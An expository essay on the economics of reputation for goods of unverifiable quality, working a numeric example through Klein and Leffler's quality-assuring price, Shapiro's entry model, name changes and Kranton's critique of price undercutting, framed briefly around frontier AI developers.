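# Reputation, unverifiable quality and market concentration, with the case of frontier AI safety

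## Quality that buyers cannot check, and what price competition does to it

Many goods vary in quality in ways that buyers cannot see when they pay. A garage can fit a cheap brake pad instead of a good one, and a restaurant can cook yesterday's fish. These savings cut a seller's costs at once without losing it any immediate sales, so a seller under pressure to lower prices is always tempted to make them. Since about 1970, economists have studied what holds sellers back. Where neither inspection nor the law helps, their main answer is reputation, because a seller that cuts quality risks losing future sales. How well this works depends on the price the seller can charge, how soon buyers hear of bad quality and, less obviously, how many sellers there are. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same problem because their customers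 can only partly check the safety of what they buy.

### What the buyer can find out, and what a court can

Goods are usually classified by when the buyer learns their quality. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, gives the style of a dress as an example of a "search quality", which a shopper can judge by looking before paying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an "experience quality", because the shopper has to buy the tin and open it to find out. An experience good is one whose quality the buyer learns only by using it.

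In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn, even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner of a repaired car cannot tell whether it needed a new part, and perhaps not even whether the mechanic fitted one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) emphasizes the buyer's ignorance of what he needs, which lets an expert cheat by selling too much or too little. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. We would expect this difference if informed buyers were harder to oversell, but it does not prove fraud, since doctors may simply like surgery less than their patients do. The term also covers goods whose buyers know exactly what they want but cannot tell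 whether they got it.

Whether a buyer can detect poor quality is separate from whether a court can enforce the seller's promise. A diner knows when a meal was poor, but no judge will rule on whether it was worth the money. Conversely, someone may wear a ring for decades without noticing that the gold is 9 carat instead of 18, though an assayer could test it and a court could act on the result.

An ordinary contract solves the problem when a court can enforce it. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) gives the example of a consultant. If the client could prove in court how hard the consultant worked, the contract could make the fee depend on effort, and the consultant would stop shirking. *Legal Remedies and Reputation as Solutions to Moral Hazard in Contracting* (Rogerson, 1981) gives two reasons why such contracts are often missing or useless. Describing complicated work precisely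 enough for a judge is expensive, and buyers won't enforce even a valid contract if suing costs more than they could recover, as it probably does for most haircuts.

Unverifiable quality is quality that buyers cannot check before purchase and that courts cannot enforce as a contract term. It occurs in both experience goods and credence goods. The difference matters for reputation because buyers can punish only what they eventually discover.

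### A single sale

The running example is an invented market in which buyers together want one unit per period. They value a high-quality unit at 10 and a low-quality one at 4, and the two cost different amounts to make.

| Quality | Value to buyer | Cost to make | Total gain from the sale | Seller's profit at price p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 4 | 6 | p − 4 |
| Low | 4 | 2 | 2 | p − 2 |

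Suppose first that the market opens only once. Two or more sellers each choose a price and a quality. Buyers see the prices but not the qualities, and then they buy.

Once a seller has set a price p, its quality cannot affect whether it makes the sale, because buyers see the quality only afterwards. Low quality costs 2 less per unit, so the seller makes low quality at any price and earns 2 more on each unit. Buyers can work this out, so they expect low quality from every seller and will pay at most 4.

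Sellers then compete on price over a low-quality good. Economists call this Bertrand competition: sellers of similar goods set prices, and buyers take the best offer. If the best offer is 3.50, a rival can ask 3.40, take the whole market and earn 1.40. Another can then ask 3.30, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches the cost of 2. Every seller therefore makes low quality and sells at 2. Buyers gain 4 − 2 = 2, whereas they would have gained 10 − 4 = 6 if they could have bought high quality at cost. Sellers earn nothing, so no one receives the other 4.

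An honest seller cannot escape this outcome by promising high quality at a price of, say, 5. Buyers who believed the promise would gain 5 per unit and would switch to that seller. But any seller who makes this promise, including the one who first made it, can deliver low quality and earn 3 per unit instead of 1. Buyers therefore assume the unit is worth only 4 and refuse to pay 5 for it. To win them back from rivals who sell at 2, the honest seller would have to match that price and lose 2 on every unit.

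Nelson's account of advertising explains why buyers can still believe some claims. A claim is believable if being believed brings the seller no extra profit from first-time sales, or if the seller can make the claim true at no cost. Buyers can generally believe that a medicine is for upset stomachs, because a firm whose customers all have upset stomachs may as well sell them a stomach remedy. The claim that it is the most soothing remedy is not believable, since the maker of the least soothing one has the same reason to make it. In the running example, "high quality" meets neither condition, because belief brings in buyers immediately and making the claim true costs 2 a unit.

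The one-period result depends on buyers seeing nothing of quality beforehand and on sellers being free to cut prices. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) changes both assumptions. The price is fixed, as it roughly is for insured patients, and each buyer gets a noisy signal of every seller's quality before choosing. Buyers buy from the seller with the best signal, and a seller that skimps on quality is less likely to have it. With enough sellers or accurate enough signals, this sustains quality that leaves buyers better off, even without repeated interaction. If the signals are too noisy, there is no trade, however many sellers compete.

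The fixed price helps keep sellers honest. At a price of 5 in the running example, an honest sale earns 1 and a dishonest one earns 3, so honesty pays as long as a cheat would win fewer than a third as many sales. If sellers can cut the price towards 4, the honest margin shrinks towards zero while the dishonest margin stays above 2. Once the price is close enough to 4, a signal that sometimes misses cheating can no longer keep anyone honest.

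### Repeated sales

Nelson observes that any power buyers have over experience qualities lies mainly in whether they buy again. Economists study that power with repeated games, in which players can base each choice on what happened in earlier rounds.

A seller can compare future profit with present profit using the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit next period, which lies between 0 and 1. A profit of 1 in every period forever, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9. The discount factor can also account for the risk that the market ends. If next year's money is worth 0.95 of this year's and the market survives the year with probability 0.95, then δ is about 0.9.

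Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives a simple case. A seller earns 5 on each honest sale, or 10 by passing off low quality once, after which buyers stay away and it earns nothing. With a discount factor of δ, honesty is worth 5/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 10, so the seller stays honest if δ is at least one half. This condition is easy to meet, since it allows a discount rate as high as 100 percent per period. But Rasmusen assumes the profit of 5 on honest sales. If competition pushes the price of high quality down to its cost, the honest seller has no future profit to protect. Economists therefore speak of a quality-assuring price, which, as Kranton (2003) explains in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, leaves enough profit to make a reputation worth keeping.

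Repetition also has to be open-ended. Suppose everyone knows that the market will close after twenty periods. In the twentieth, the seller has no future sales to protect and makes low quality. Buyers foresee this, so nothing the seller does in the nineteenth can affect the twentieth, and it makes low quality then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. Game theorists call this the chainstore paradox, after Reinhard Selten's example of a retailer trying to scare off entrants in one town after another. The argument does not apply if the market has a constant chance of closing each period, because no period is then known to be the last. It still applies when the closing date is uncertain, as long as everyone knows it will come before some fixed year.

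Threats in such a game must also be believable. The standard requirement, subgame perfection, is that the player would actually carry out the threat when the time came. In the running example, buyers would not carry out a threat to stop buying from everyone if one seller cheats, because a low-quality unit priced at 2 still leaves them 2 better off than no unit. They could believably threaten to leave the cheating seller for another on equal terms. Switching leaves them no worse off, and they have good reason to do it if they expect the seller to keep cheating. That expectation is correct, because a seller with no customers left to impress has no reason to reform.

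None of this shows that repetition *will* produce high quality. Under the folk theorem, almost any pattern of conduct can be an equilibrium when players are patient enough and the game is unlikely to end soon. With three or more players, a further condition is needed to ensure that the others can punish one player without punishing themselves. Rasmusen points out that the possible equilibria include erratic sequences such as high, high, low, high, low. Permanent low quality is always an equilibrium. If buyers expect low quality whatever a seller has done in the past, a seller that makes a high-quality unit and sells it at 2 loses 2 today and gains nothing tomorrow. A theory of reputation therefore has to explain why buyers and sellers would settle on the good equilibrium, which is harder than proving that it exists.

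### Two meanings of reputation

So far, buyers have known that the seller does whatever is most profitable. Its reputation is their expectation of how it will behave, sustained by how it has behaved in the past. They trust it because cheating would reduce its profits. If it cheats, they stop trusting it, even though they have learned nothing new about its character.

In ordinary speech, "reputation" more often means a belief about what type of seller someone is. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis compare a chef who has talent or lacks it with a chef who decides each morning whether to buy good ingredients. Diners can learn about talent from past meals, but to judge the ingredients they have to work out what the chef has an incentive to buy. Most real restaurants involve both. Mailath and Samuelson (2015), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, survey models that combine the two, in which a long-lived player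 may be a "normal" type, which follows its interest, or a "commitment" type, which behaves in a set way regardless.

Even a little doubt about types can change the outcome. Suppose a single seller in the running example faces buyers for only two periods and charges whatever they will pay. Buyers think the seller is equally likely to be an opportunist or a type that always makes high quality. If the opportunist makes high quality in the first period, buyers learn nothing and pay up to 7 in the second (halfway between 4 and 10). The opportunist then delivers low quality for a profit of 5. If it makes low quality in the first period, it saves 2, but buyers then know it is an opportunist and will pay only 4, which leaves it a second-period profit of 2. Making high quality in the first period therefore costs the opportunist 2 and earns it an extra 3 a period later, which is worthwhile if δ is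 at least two thirds. With only two periods, backward induction would rule this out if buyers knew the seller's type for certain.

### Concentration, market power and similar products

Market concentration is the degree to which a few sellers make most of the sales. Competition authorities often measure it by adding the squares of the sellers' market shares. For n sellers of equal size the sum is 1/n, so in simple models the number of sellers serves as the measure, and a smaller n means higher concentration.

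Market power, the ability to keep price above cost without losing customers, need not follow from concentration. A market with two sellers is highly concentrated, yet in the one-period game two are enough to drive the price to 2. Rasmusen works through a model by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro that also has two sellers, except that customers pay a cost to switch between them. Production is free in that model, but both firms charge twice the switching cost. More sellers can even mean higher prices. Rogerson reports Mark Satterthwaite's argument that this can happen with services people choose by asking friends, such as medical care. The more doctors there are, the less each friend knows about any one of them, so recommendations become scarcer, patients respond less to price, and fees may rise.

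Market power does not by itself produce quality either. A lone seller in the one-period game would still make low quality, because it costs less to make and buyers still cannot check quality. The seller would charge 4, whereas competing sellers charge 2, so buyers would lose the gain of 2 they had under competition.

Sellers of goods that differ in taste or style can each raise their price a little and keep some of their customers, however many rivals they have. *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signaling* (2019) finds that, among firms whose products differ in both taste and quality, price competition softens further when buyers have to infer quality from price. The sellers in the running example have no such protection, because their products are similar and buyers who expect the same quality from all of them choose on price alone.

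## The price premium that makes honesty pay

Repeat business gives a seller a reason to stay honest only if honest sales earn it a profit. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out how far above cost the price must be to keep a seller honest. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

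### Klein and Leffler's argument

Klein and Leffler start from a market for a good of unverifiable quality. Sellers care only about money. Buyers know which seller they are dealing with and what each quality costs to make.

Buyers also tell each other everything. If a seller cheats one of them, all of them know by the next period, and they never forget. From then on nobody will pay that seller more than the price of low quality. The seller cannot start again under another name, and nobody knows of a date by which it will stop trading. (If they did, trust would unravel backwards from that date, as in the chainstore paradox.)

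Customers here are about as well informed as they could be without seeing the quality itself, but that does not make sellers honest. At a price of 4, a seller who cheats saves 2 on each unit and gives up no future profit. The threat of losing customers deters cheating only if selling to them honestly is profitable.

To find the price at which they are, write c_H for the cost of high quality and c_L for the cost of low quality. An honest seller earns p − c_H on a unit in every period, which is worth (p − c_H)/(1 − δ). A cheat earns p − c_L once. After that it can sell only low quality, at cost, and earns nothing. Honesty pays if

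(p − c_H)/(1 − δ) ≥ p − c_L.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in p gives δp ≥ c_H − (1 − δ)c_L. Dividing by δ gives the lowest price that works, which is the quality-assuring price:

p* = c_H + ((1 − δ)/δ)(c_H − c_L).

The second term is the reputation premium. The fraction (1 − δ)/δ is the interest rate per period, so the premium is one period's interest on the money the seller could save by cheating. Klein and Leffler compare it to "protection money" that buyers pay to get what the seller promised.

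In the running example, with δ at 0.9, p* is 4 + (1/9) × 2, or about 4.22. A seller that cheats at this price saves 2 now and loses 0.22 in every later period, and the present value of those losses is also 2. With δ at 0.5, the interest rate is 100 percent and p* rises to 6.

A high enough price usually keeps a seller honest, even though it also makes cheating more profitable, because a cheat collects the higher price once and an honest seller collects it in every period. This can fail if a cheat can sell far more than usual before word gets out. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5 percent, no price could keep a seller honest if the extra sales exceeded 20 times the normal amount. With δ at 0.9, p* rises from 4.22 to 6 if a cheat can sell five times its normal amount, and no such price exists if it can sell ten times. Klein and Leffler's extreme case is money, which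 costs almost nothing to produce in any quantity, and they suggest that this is why governments usually supply it.

The length of a period also matters. Klein and Leffler take it to be the time between one purchase and the next, so a smaller premium is enough to assure quality in goods that people buy often. If δ is 0.9 for a year, it is only about 0.59 for a good that everyone replaces every five years, and p* is then 5.39. They think this helps to explain franchise chains. A traveller may never eat at the same roadside restaurant twice, but he may well pass another branch within the week, and his experience at the first affects whether he stops. A firm with many products gets a similar benefit if buyers who are unhappy with one product avoid the others.

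### The most that buyers will pay

Klein and Leffler note that the premium may be larger than the benefit buyers get from better quality. In the running example, low quality is always on sale at 2, because anyone can make it and buyers need not trust the seller. A buyer values it at 4, so he gains 2 by buying it. He will choose high quality, which he values at 10, only if its price p leaves him a gain of at least 2, so he will pay no more than 8.

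| δ | p* | Buyer's gain at p* | What buyers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.22 | 5.78 | High quality |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | High quality |
| 1/3 | 8 | 2 | Either |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0 | Low quality at 2 |

The price p* reaches 8, the most buyers will pay, when δ = 1/3 and (1 − δ)/δ is 2. If δ is any lower, buyers won't pay enough to keep sellers honest. The market then goes back to low quality at a price of 2, and the total gain from each sale falls from 6 to 2. With an annual δ of 0.9, reputation can just about support high quality in a good that people buy every ten years, at a price of 7.74, but not in one they buy every eleven years.

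When δ is above 1/3, the total gain is 6 at any premium, not counting what sellers spend to win trust. The premium affects only how buyers and sellers split that gain. When sellers are patient, buyers get nearly all of it, only 0.22 less than they would get if they could see the quality and paid 4.

The ceiling should be higher for goods whose failure does more harm. Klein and Leffler cite figures from 1978 in which generic products had 7 percent of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1 percent for children's aspirin. They suggest that many people who say all aspirin is alike still pay for a brand when the patient is their child. The difference fits the theory, but it shows only that parents want more assurance, not that the branded tablets were better.

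### Reputation as an investment

Klein and Leffler's buyers trust any seller that charges enough and has not cheated. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) describes warier buyers, who judge a seller by the quality it delivered last period and pay a newcomer only what low quality would fetch. Their caution is sensible, because if buyers in the running example would pay a stranger even 3, anyone could enter, sell low quality for a profit of 1 a unit and disappear.

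An honest newcomer must therefore sell its first units, which cost 4 to make, for 2. If the price for established sellers is 4.22, it then earns a premium of 0.22 a unit in every later period, and the present value of those premiums at entry exactly equals its initial loss of 2. A higher price would make entry profitable and attract more sellers, while at a lower price established sellers would do better to cut quality and leave. The only price that avoids both outcomes is Shapiro's p = c(q) + r(c(q) − c(q₀)), where q₀ is the lowest quality on the market and r is the interest rate. This is the same p* that Klein and Leffler's argument identifies as the lowest price that keeps sellers honest. In Shapiro's argument, the threat of entry also makes it the highest price that can last.

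An established seller's profit is therefore a return on what it spent to become established. Shapiro warns that accounts that leave reputation out of a firm's assets overstate its rate of return. An investigator might conclude that the firm has market power, even though every seller in Shapiro's model takes the market price as given. The warning applies only to firms that made losses to build their reputations, because a firm that buyers happened to trust from the start has no such cost to recover.

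Shapiro also uses the formula to judge minimum quality standards. The premium depends on how much a seller can save by cheating, so a law that bans the cheapest goods reduces it. If the law required a quality that cost at least 3 to make, p* in the running example would fall from 4.22 to 4.11. Shapiro finds that some minimum standard raises buyers' total welfare, even though no buyer in his model gets worse quality than he expected. People who want the cheapest goods lose, and the best standard in his model bans goods that some of them would have bought.

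### Where the profit goes

If newcomers do not have to start at a loss, the premium appears to be pure profit. In the running example, sellers together earn 0.22 a period, a stream worth 0.22/0.1 ≈ 2.22 today. Normally such profits attract entrants, who bid the price down to cost. Here, entrants cannot gain customers by undercutting as long as buyers suspect low quality at any price below 4.22.

Klein and Leffler argue that sellers will compete instead by spending on things that are worthless without the firm's good name, such as a logo or an expensive sign, until the cost equals the value of the future premiums. This spending works like collateral, because an owner who cheats cannot recover the money by selling the sign. Competition also pushes sellers towards things customers can enjoy, which may be why expensive shops have carpets cut to fit the floor.

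Specialized equipment can also give a seller something to lose by cheating. Suppose 0.22 of the cost of 4 is the return on a machine that is useful only for making high quality and has no resale value. Once the seller has bought it, carrying on costs only 3.78 a unit, so a price of 4 gives the seller 0.22 a unit to lose without any further premium. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, likewise finds that price can equal average cost and still exceed the cost of making one more unit. The incentive to stay honest depends on the gap between the price and the costs a seller could still avoid. Franchisers can create such a gap on purpose. Klein and Leffler describe contracts in which the franchiser keeps control of the land while the franchisee pays for the fittings, which he would lose if the franchiser ended the contract.

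Advertising fits this account even when it contains no information about the product. Klein and Leffler think heavy advertising shows buyers how much a seller expects to earn from future sales, and so how much it would lose by cheating. Nelson had argued instead that the sellers with the best products advertise most. Klein and Leffler's view would explain why firms publicize the large fees they pay celebrities. Firms that wanted to pass off the endorsements as sincere would keep the fees quiet. It also means the celebrity need not use the product.

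*Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) points out a gap in this reasoning. If all sellers have the same costs and buyers know them, buyers can tell from the price alone whether a seller has enough to lose. A trusted seller then gains nothing by buying an expensive sign, and neither does an untrusted one unless buyers happen to treat signs as a reason for trust. Trusted sellers can keep their profits indefinitely, even with free entry, because a newcomer would attract no customers at any price. Spending absorbs the profit only under some further assumption about why sellers would spend.

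Rasmusen (1989), in *A Simple Model of Product Quality with Elastic Demand*, makes the simplest such assumption, that each seller pays a fixed, unrecoverable cost once to enter the market. The price must still be p* to keep sellers honest. Sellers enter until each one's share of the future premiums just covers the entry cost, which determines how much each sells. Dividing total demand by that amount gives the number of sellers.

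If it costs 0.2 to enter the running example, premiums worth 2.22 can support 11 sellers. Each has an eleventh of the market and premiums worth 0.202. A twelfth seller would reduce everyone's share to 0.185, which is less than it cost to get in. (In the version in Rasmusen's textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, profits arrive at the end of each period, so they are worth only 2 in total and support 10 sellers.)

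The entry cost must be a single payment. If sellers instead had to pay a fixed fee every period to stay in business, a fee that used up the whole premium would leave them nothing to lose by cheating, and a smaller fee would leave some profit to attract new entrants. A one-time cost discourages newcomers, but sellers who have already paid it still have the full stream of premiums to protect.

In this model the number of sellers depends on the premium, not the other way round. If entry cost 1 instead of 0.2, the market would have room for only two sellers, but the price would still be 4.22, so a lack of competition doesn't explain why they charge more than cost. A larger premium makes room for more sellers. With δ at 0.5, the premiums are worth 4 and can support 20 sellers at an entry cost of 0.2. If buyers could see quality before paying, two equal sellers would compete the price down to 4,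 and neither would recover even an entry cost of 0.2.

Orosel and Zauner (2011), in *Quality Diversity and Prices in Markets for Experience Goods*, extend this to a market with many possible levels of quality. Sellers of identical goods usually want to differentiate themselves, because otherwise they compete their profits away. They have less reason to differentiate here, because the quality-assuring price keeps competition from driving prices down to cost. Orosel and Zauner show that if buyers' willingness to pay rises at least in proportion to the cost of quality, only the best and the worst goods will be on sale.

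Organic food appears to fit this pattern, and semi-organic products are rare. In 2006, American organic soybeans sold for an average of $9.16 a bushel more than conventional ones, though they cost at most $6.20 more to grow. The theory predicts a price gap larger than the cost gap. But inspectors certify organic farms in the United States, so buyers do not rely on the grower's reputation alone. Farmers also need several years to convert their land, so some of the extra $2.96 may reflect short supply.

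### When buyers do not know what quality costs

Buyers can calculate p* only if they know sellers' costs. Klein and Leffler admit that few buyers do, and think buyers may instead follow rules of thumb that have served them well, such as trusting brands that advertise heavily. Rasmusen and Perri study what happens when some sellers are better than others at making high-quality goods and buyers cannot tell which.

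Suppose the running example has a second group of sellers, who spend 5 to make a high-quality unit but, like everyone else, can make a low-quality one for 2. At a price of 4.22 they would lose money on every honest sale, so they would always cheat. Buyers could then no longer tell from a price of 4.22 whether they would get high quality.

One solution is a price high enough to keep even the less efficient sellers honest. For them p* is 5 + (1/9) × 3, or 5.33. Buyers would be safe at that price but would pay 1.11 more than efficient sellers need to stay honest. Rasmusen and Perri point out that such a market might consist entirely of inefficient sellers, if those were the ones buyers trusted. An efficient seller could not win customers by charging less, because buyers would take the lower price as a sign of low quality.

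The alternative is for efficient sellers to spend money that the others could not afford to. An inefficient seller that planned to cheat once at a price of 4.22 would make 4.22 − 2 = 2.22 per unit of sales. If buyers trust only sellers that have visibly spent 2.22 per unit of sales on entering, cheating no longer pays. An efficient seller can afford this because its future premiums are worth exactly 2.22. The spending uses up all of its profit, as Klein and Leffler predicted, because spending any less would leave cheating profitable for inefficient sellers.

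The result depends on both groups having the same cost of making *low* quality. If low quality cost the inefficient sellers 3, a cheat would make only 1.22. The efficient sellers could then keep them out by spending 1.22 on advertising, and would still make a profit of 1. If low quality cost the inefficient sellers 1, a cheat would make 3.22, which is more than an honest seller's premiums are worth, so no amount of spending would separate the two groups. Expensive advertising is therefore a poor guide to quality when sellers who are inefficient at making a good product can make a bad one more cheaply than their rivals.

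### When a cheat can change its name

In a footnote, Klein and Leffler rule out cheats returning under new names, but their result depends on this assumption. If buyers trusted any unknown seller that charged 4.22, a cheat could sell low quality under a different name every period and make 2.22 on each unit, ten times what an honest seller makes.

Shapiro's version avoids this problem. A seller that cheats and comes back under a new name must, like any newcomer, lose 2 on each unit before it can earn premiums worth 2, so it gains nothing from the new name. The same is true if every newcomer must first sink money into a brand or pay an entry cost that uses up its expected profit, because a returning cheat would have to do so again.

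This protection has a drawback, which Friedman and Resnick studied with online communities in mind in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They describe a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in a chat group. When members found her out, she moved to other groups with other stories. At last report, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. Each can see the record attached to the other's name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Cooperation survives if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, because this discourages players from misbehaving and starting again under a new name. A kinder rule, distrusting newcomers only after an established player has misbehaved, fails if players sometimes make mistakes or a few are malicious. Friedman and Resnick prove that, under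 those conditions, no rule can achieve much more cooperation than treating all newcomers badly at first.

How wasteful this is depends on the form the dues take. Shapiro's newcomers sell high-quality goods at the low-quality price, so buyers gain what the sellers lose. In Friedman and Resnick's model, an established player who refuses to cooperate with an honest newcomer destroys some of the value they could have created together. An entry fee would avoid that loss, since it only transfers money, but it would keep out people who expect to gain little from joining.

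They also propose that a trusted body issue each person one pseudonym per community, which can never be replaced. Members could then stay anonymous but could not discard their records. The idea may be useful for AI agents, which can also acquire new identities easily.

Real firms do change their names to escape their records. McDevitt (2011) found in *Names and Reputations* that a residential plumbing firm with a record of complaints one standard deviation above the mean was 133 percent more likely to change its name. This contradicts Klein and Leffler's assumption, though it doesn't show that the new names won customers back. Firms that had invested more in themselves, for example through advertising, were more likely to change their names than to close. Advertising would be perfect collateral only if it lost all its value when a firm dropped its name, and then it would give the firm no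 reason to stay in business under a new one.

There is some evidence that a new name can work. The working paper *Banking on a Corporate Rebrand* (2026) studies American banks with German names after the United States entered the First World War in 1917. The few that kept their names lost assets, deposits and market share relative to other banks, and those that changed them limited the damage. But these banks had not cheated anyone. Their depositors may have known that a renamed bank was the same one and simply disliked the old name, whereas a firm that has cheated needs its customers not to recognize it.

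## Whether rivals undercut the premium

The quality-assuring price can last only if no seller gains by charging less. Klein and Leffler rely on buyers' suspicion of any price below p*, which in effect makes p* a minimum price. Similarly, no seller in Allen's model cuts its price, because buyers know that a lower price would make low quality more profitable than high quality.

Kranton disagrees, showing that a seller can sometimes cut its price for one period and still profit most by delivering high quality. Buyers who understood this would switch to the cheaper seller, and competition would then remove the premium that gives sellers a reason to maintain quality.

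### A discount that buyers should believe

In each period of Kranton's model, sellers post prices, each buyer chooses a seller and pays, and the sellers then decide what quality to produce, as with goods made to order.

By the time a seller chooses quality, it already has the buyer's money. In the running example, low quality saves it 2 per unit whether the buyer paid 4.50 or 4.40, so today's price has no effect on what it gains per unit by cheating. Cheating loses it profit on later sales, which depends on later prices and on how many customers it has then. Klein and Leffler's comparison does not show this because it uses the same price in every period. A seller that charges too little for a single period may have no reason to cheat, although it would if it charged too little forever.

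Suppose δ is 0.8. A profit of 1 in every period, starting next period, is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 today, and p* is 4 + (0.2/0.8) × 2 = 4.50. Two sellers charge this price and each have half the market. One cuts its price to 4.40 for a single period, attracts 75 percent of the buyers and then goes back to 4.50.

If the new customers stay, cheating saves the seller 2 on each of 0.75 units, or 1.5. It also loses the seller a profit of 0.5 on 0.75 units in every later period, which is worth 0.75 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.5 today. The gain equals the loss, so the offer of high quality is only just credible. If the seller's share falls back to 50 percent in later periods, cheating still saves it 1.5 but loses it only 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.0. The seller would cheat, so buyers should not believe the offer.

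| Seller's share in later periods | Gain from cheating now | Future profit lost | Should buyers believe the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 | No |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.2 | No |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | Only just |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | Yes |

The price is 4.40 in every row. Klein and Leffler observe in a footnote that a seller needs a smaller premium to stay honest if buyers expect its sales to grow. They do not consider that the seller might cause that growth by cutting its price.

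The discount is also profitable when the customers stay. Without it, the seller would earn 0.25 in every period, worth 1.25 in total. With it, the seller earns 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 today and 1.5 from later periods, for a total of 1.80. The seller would gain from any discount price above about 3.67, which is below the cost of making the unit.

### Why no honest price survives

Kranton's general formula allows for sellers whose sales vary. Write s for a seller's average share of the market and S for the largest share it might have in any one period. The quality-assuring price becomes

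p* = c_H + ((1 − δ)/δ)(S/s)(c_H − c_L).

If the seller's share never changes, S/s is 1 and the formula is the same as before. If its share varies, the seller is most tempted to cheat when it has more customers than usual, because it can save money on all of them and expects to have fewer later. The premium must be large enough to keep it honest at those times.

Her objection to the earlier models depends on two conditions. Condition A, which makes the price cut worth offering, is that it wins enough lasting customers for the profit on them to outweigh what the seller gives up by charging less. Condition B, which makes the cut believable, is that it does not raise the ratio S/s. In the example, the ratio stays at 1 if the new customers remain and rises to 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 if they leave.

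Kranton proves that when both conditions hold, and sellers do not base their prices on what anyone charged in the past, no equilibrium has high quality in every period. A price below p* cannot last, because sellers would cheat. At p* or any higher price, a seller can gain by cutting its price for one period, and buyers should believe it. No price is left. A harsher response to cheating would not help, because her proof already assumes the worst that buyers can do, which is to leave a cheat with no profit ever again. (She considers only equilibria in which all sellers charge the same price and nobody chooses at random.)

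In her own illustration, some buyers are loyal to one seller and others switch. Suppose each of two sellers in the running example has 20 percent of the market as loyal customers, and in some periods the other 60 percent all buy from one of them. Each seller's share averages 50 percent but can reach 80 percent, so S/s is 1.6 and p* rises from 4.50 to 4.80. Suppose one seller then offers a discount that could attract the whole market for a period. Cheating every buyer would save it 2. At a later profit of 0.8 a unit, it would lose at least that much by cheating only if its average share were at least 62.5 percent from then on. The discount is therefore believable if it permanently wins over at least 12.5 of the rival's 20 percentage points of loyal customers.

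A seller cannot have the whole market while some buyers are loyal to its rivals. In Kranton's version, however, the largest possible share is 100 percent even before the discount, so condition B holds automatically. With the correct figure, condition B holds only if the seller wins over enough of its rivals' loyal buyers.

Buyers trusted the offer of 4.40 because they expected the price to return to 4.50, but the seller and its rival will be just as tempted to cut prices next period. If buyers come to expect 4.40 permanently, even a seller with 75 percent of the market would lose only 0.75 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.2 by cheating and gain 1.5, so buyers would no longer have reason to trust the offer. Kranton's proof does not show what happens next, but one possibility is the outcome of the one-period game, in which everyone sells low quality at 2.

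This argument depends heavily on the restriction on sellers' strategies. Kranton calls a strategy "collusive" if it depends on past prices, and she rules out such strategies to represent sellers who cannot act together, perhaps because the law forbids it. But this also rules out a seller cutting its price on its own to win back customers. In her model, a seller that has just lost half its customers to a rival keeps charging 4.50. If buyers expected it to cut its price and win them back, they would expect the rival's gains to be temporary and would have no reason to trust the rival's discount. Fear of such a response may even keep prices up without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it depends on how many sellers there are.

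Undercutting is therefore most dangerous to quality where customers are willing to switch once and then stay. People who always take the lowest price will leave just as easily, so a seller that attracts them with a discount has little future profit to protect. But switching banks or telephone companies is a nuisance, and customers who have done it once may not do it again for years. This also makes them harder to attract, so the discount may have to be large.

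### What a low price tells buyers

The earlier models rule out undercutting by assuming that buyers distrust a low price. Kranton objects that this distrust is sometimes mistaken, and she finds support in the work of Shapiro, whom she criticizes. In his model, newcomers have to start at the price of low quality, an assumption he calls necessary for any equilibrium to exist. An honest newcomer therefore charges 2 for a unit that its buyers expect to be worth 4 and find to be worth 10. Buyers never learn to expect this, even though it happens with one newcomer after another. Shapiro admitted in the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), that these expectations were "not fully rational", because newcomers' quality is on average better than the minimum.

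Shapiro accepted that his model has no equilibrium in which buyers judge new products correctly, because if they paid newcomers more, cheats could profit by entering, selling once and disappearing. That problem concerns sellers without a record, whereas Kranton's undercutter is an established seller that everyone knows to have been honest. Buyers have less excuse for misjudging such a seller, so Kranton's case against distrust is stronger than Shapiro's admission alone would suggest.

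Distrust of discounts can nevertheless be rational if it is universal. Suppose buyers permanently stop buying from any seller that has ever charged less than p*. A seller that cuts its price then has no future sales to protect, so it produces low quality, and the buyers were right to leave. Neither buyers nor sellers are making a mistake, and p* remains the minimum price.

Kranton excludes this possibility by assuming that buyers do not hold past prices against a seller, because she thinks it unrealistic that they would punish a firm for selling them high quality at a discount. This seems right for most shoppers. A customer who got a good unit for 4.40 would have to abandon the seller merely because he expected everyone else to do so, and it is hard to see how thousands of strangers would come to share that expectation. A shared expectation is easier to imagine in a small trade whose customers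 talk to one another and regard low-priced work as a disgrace.

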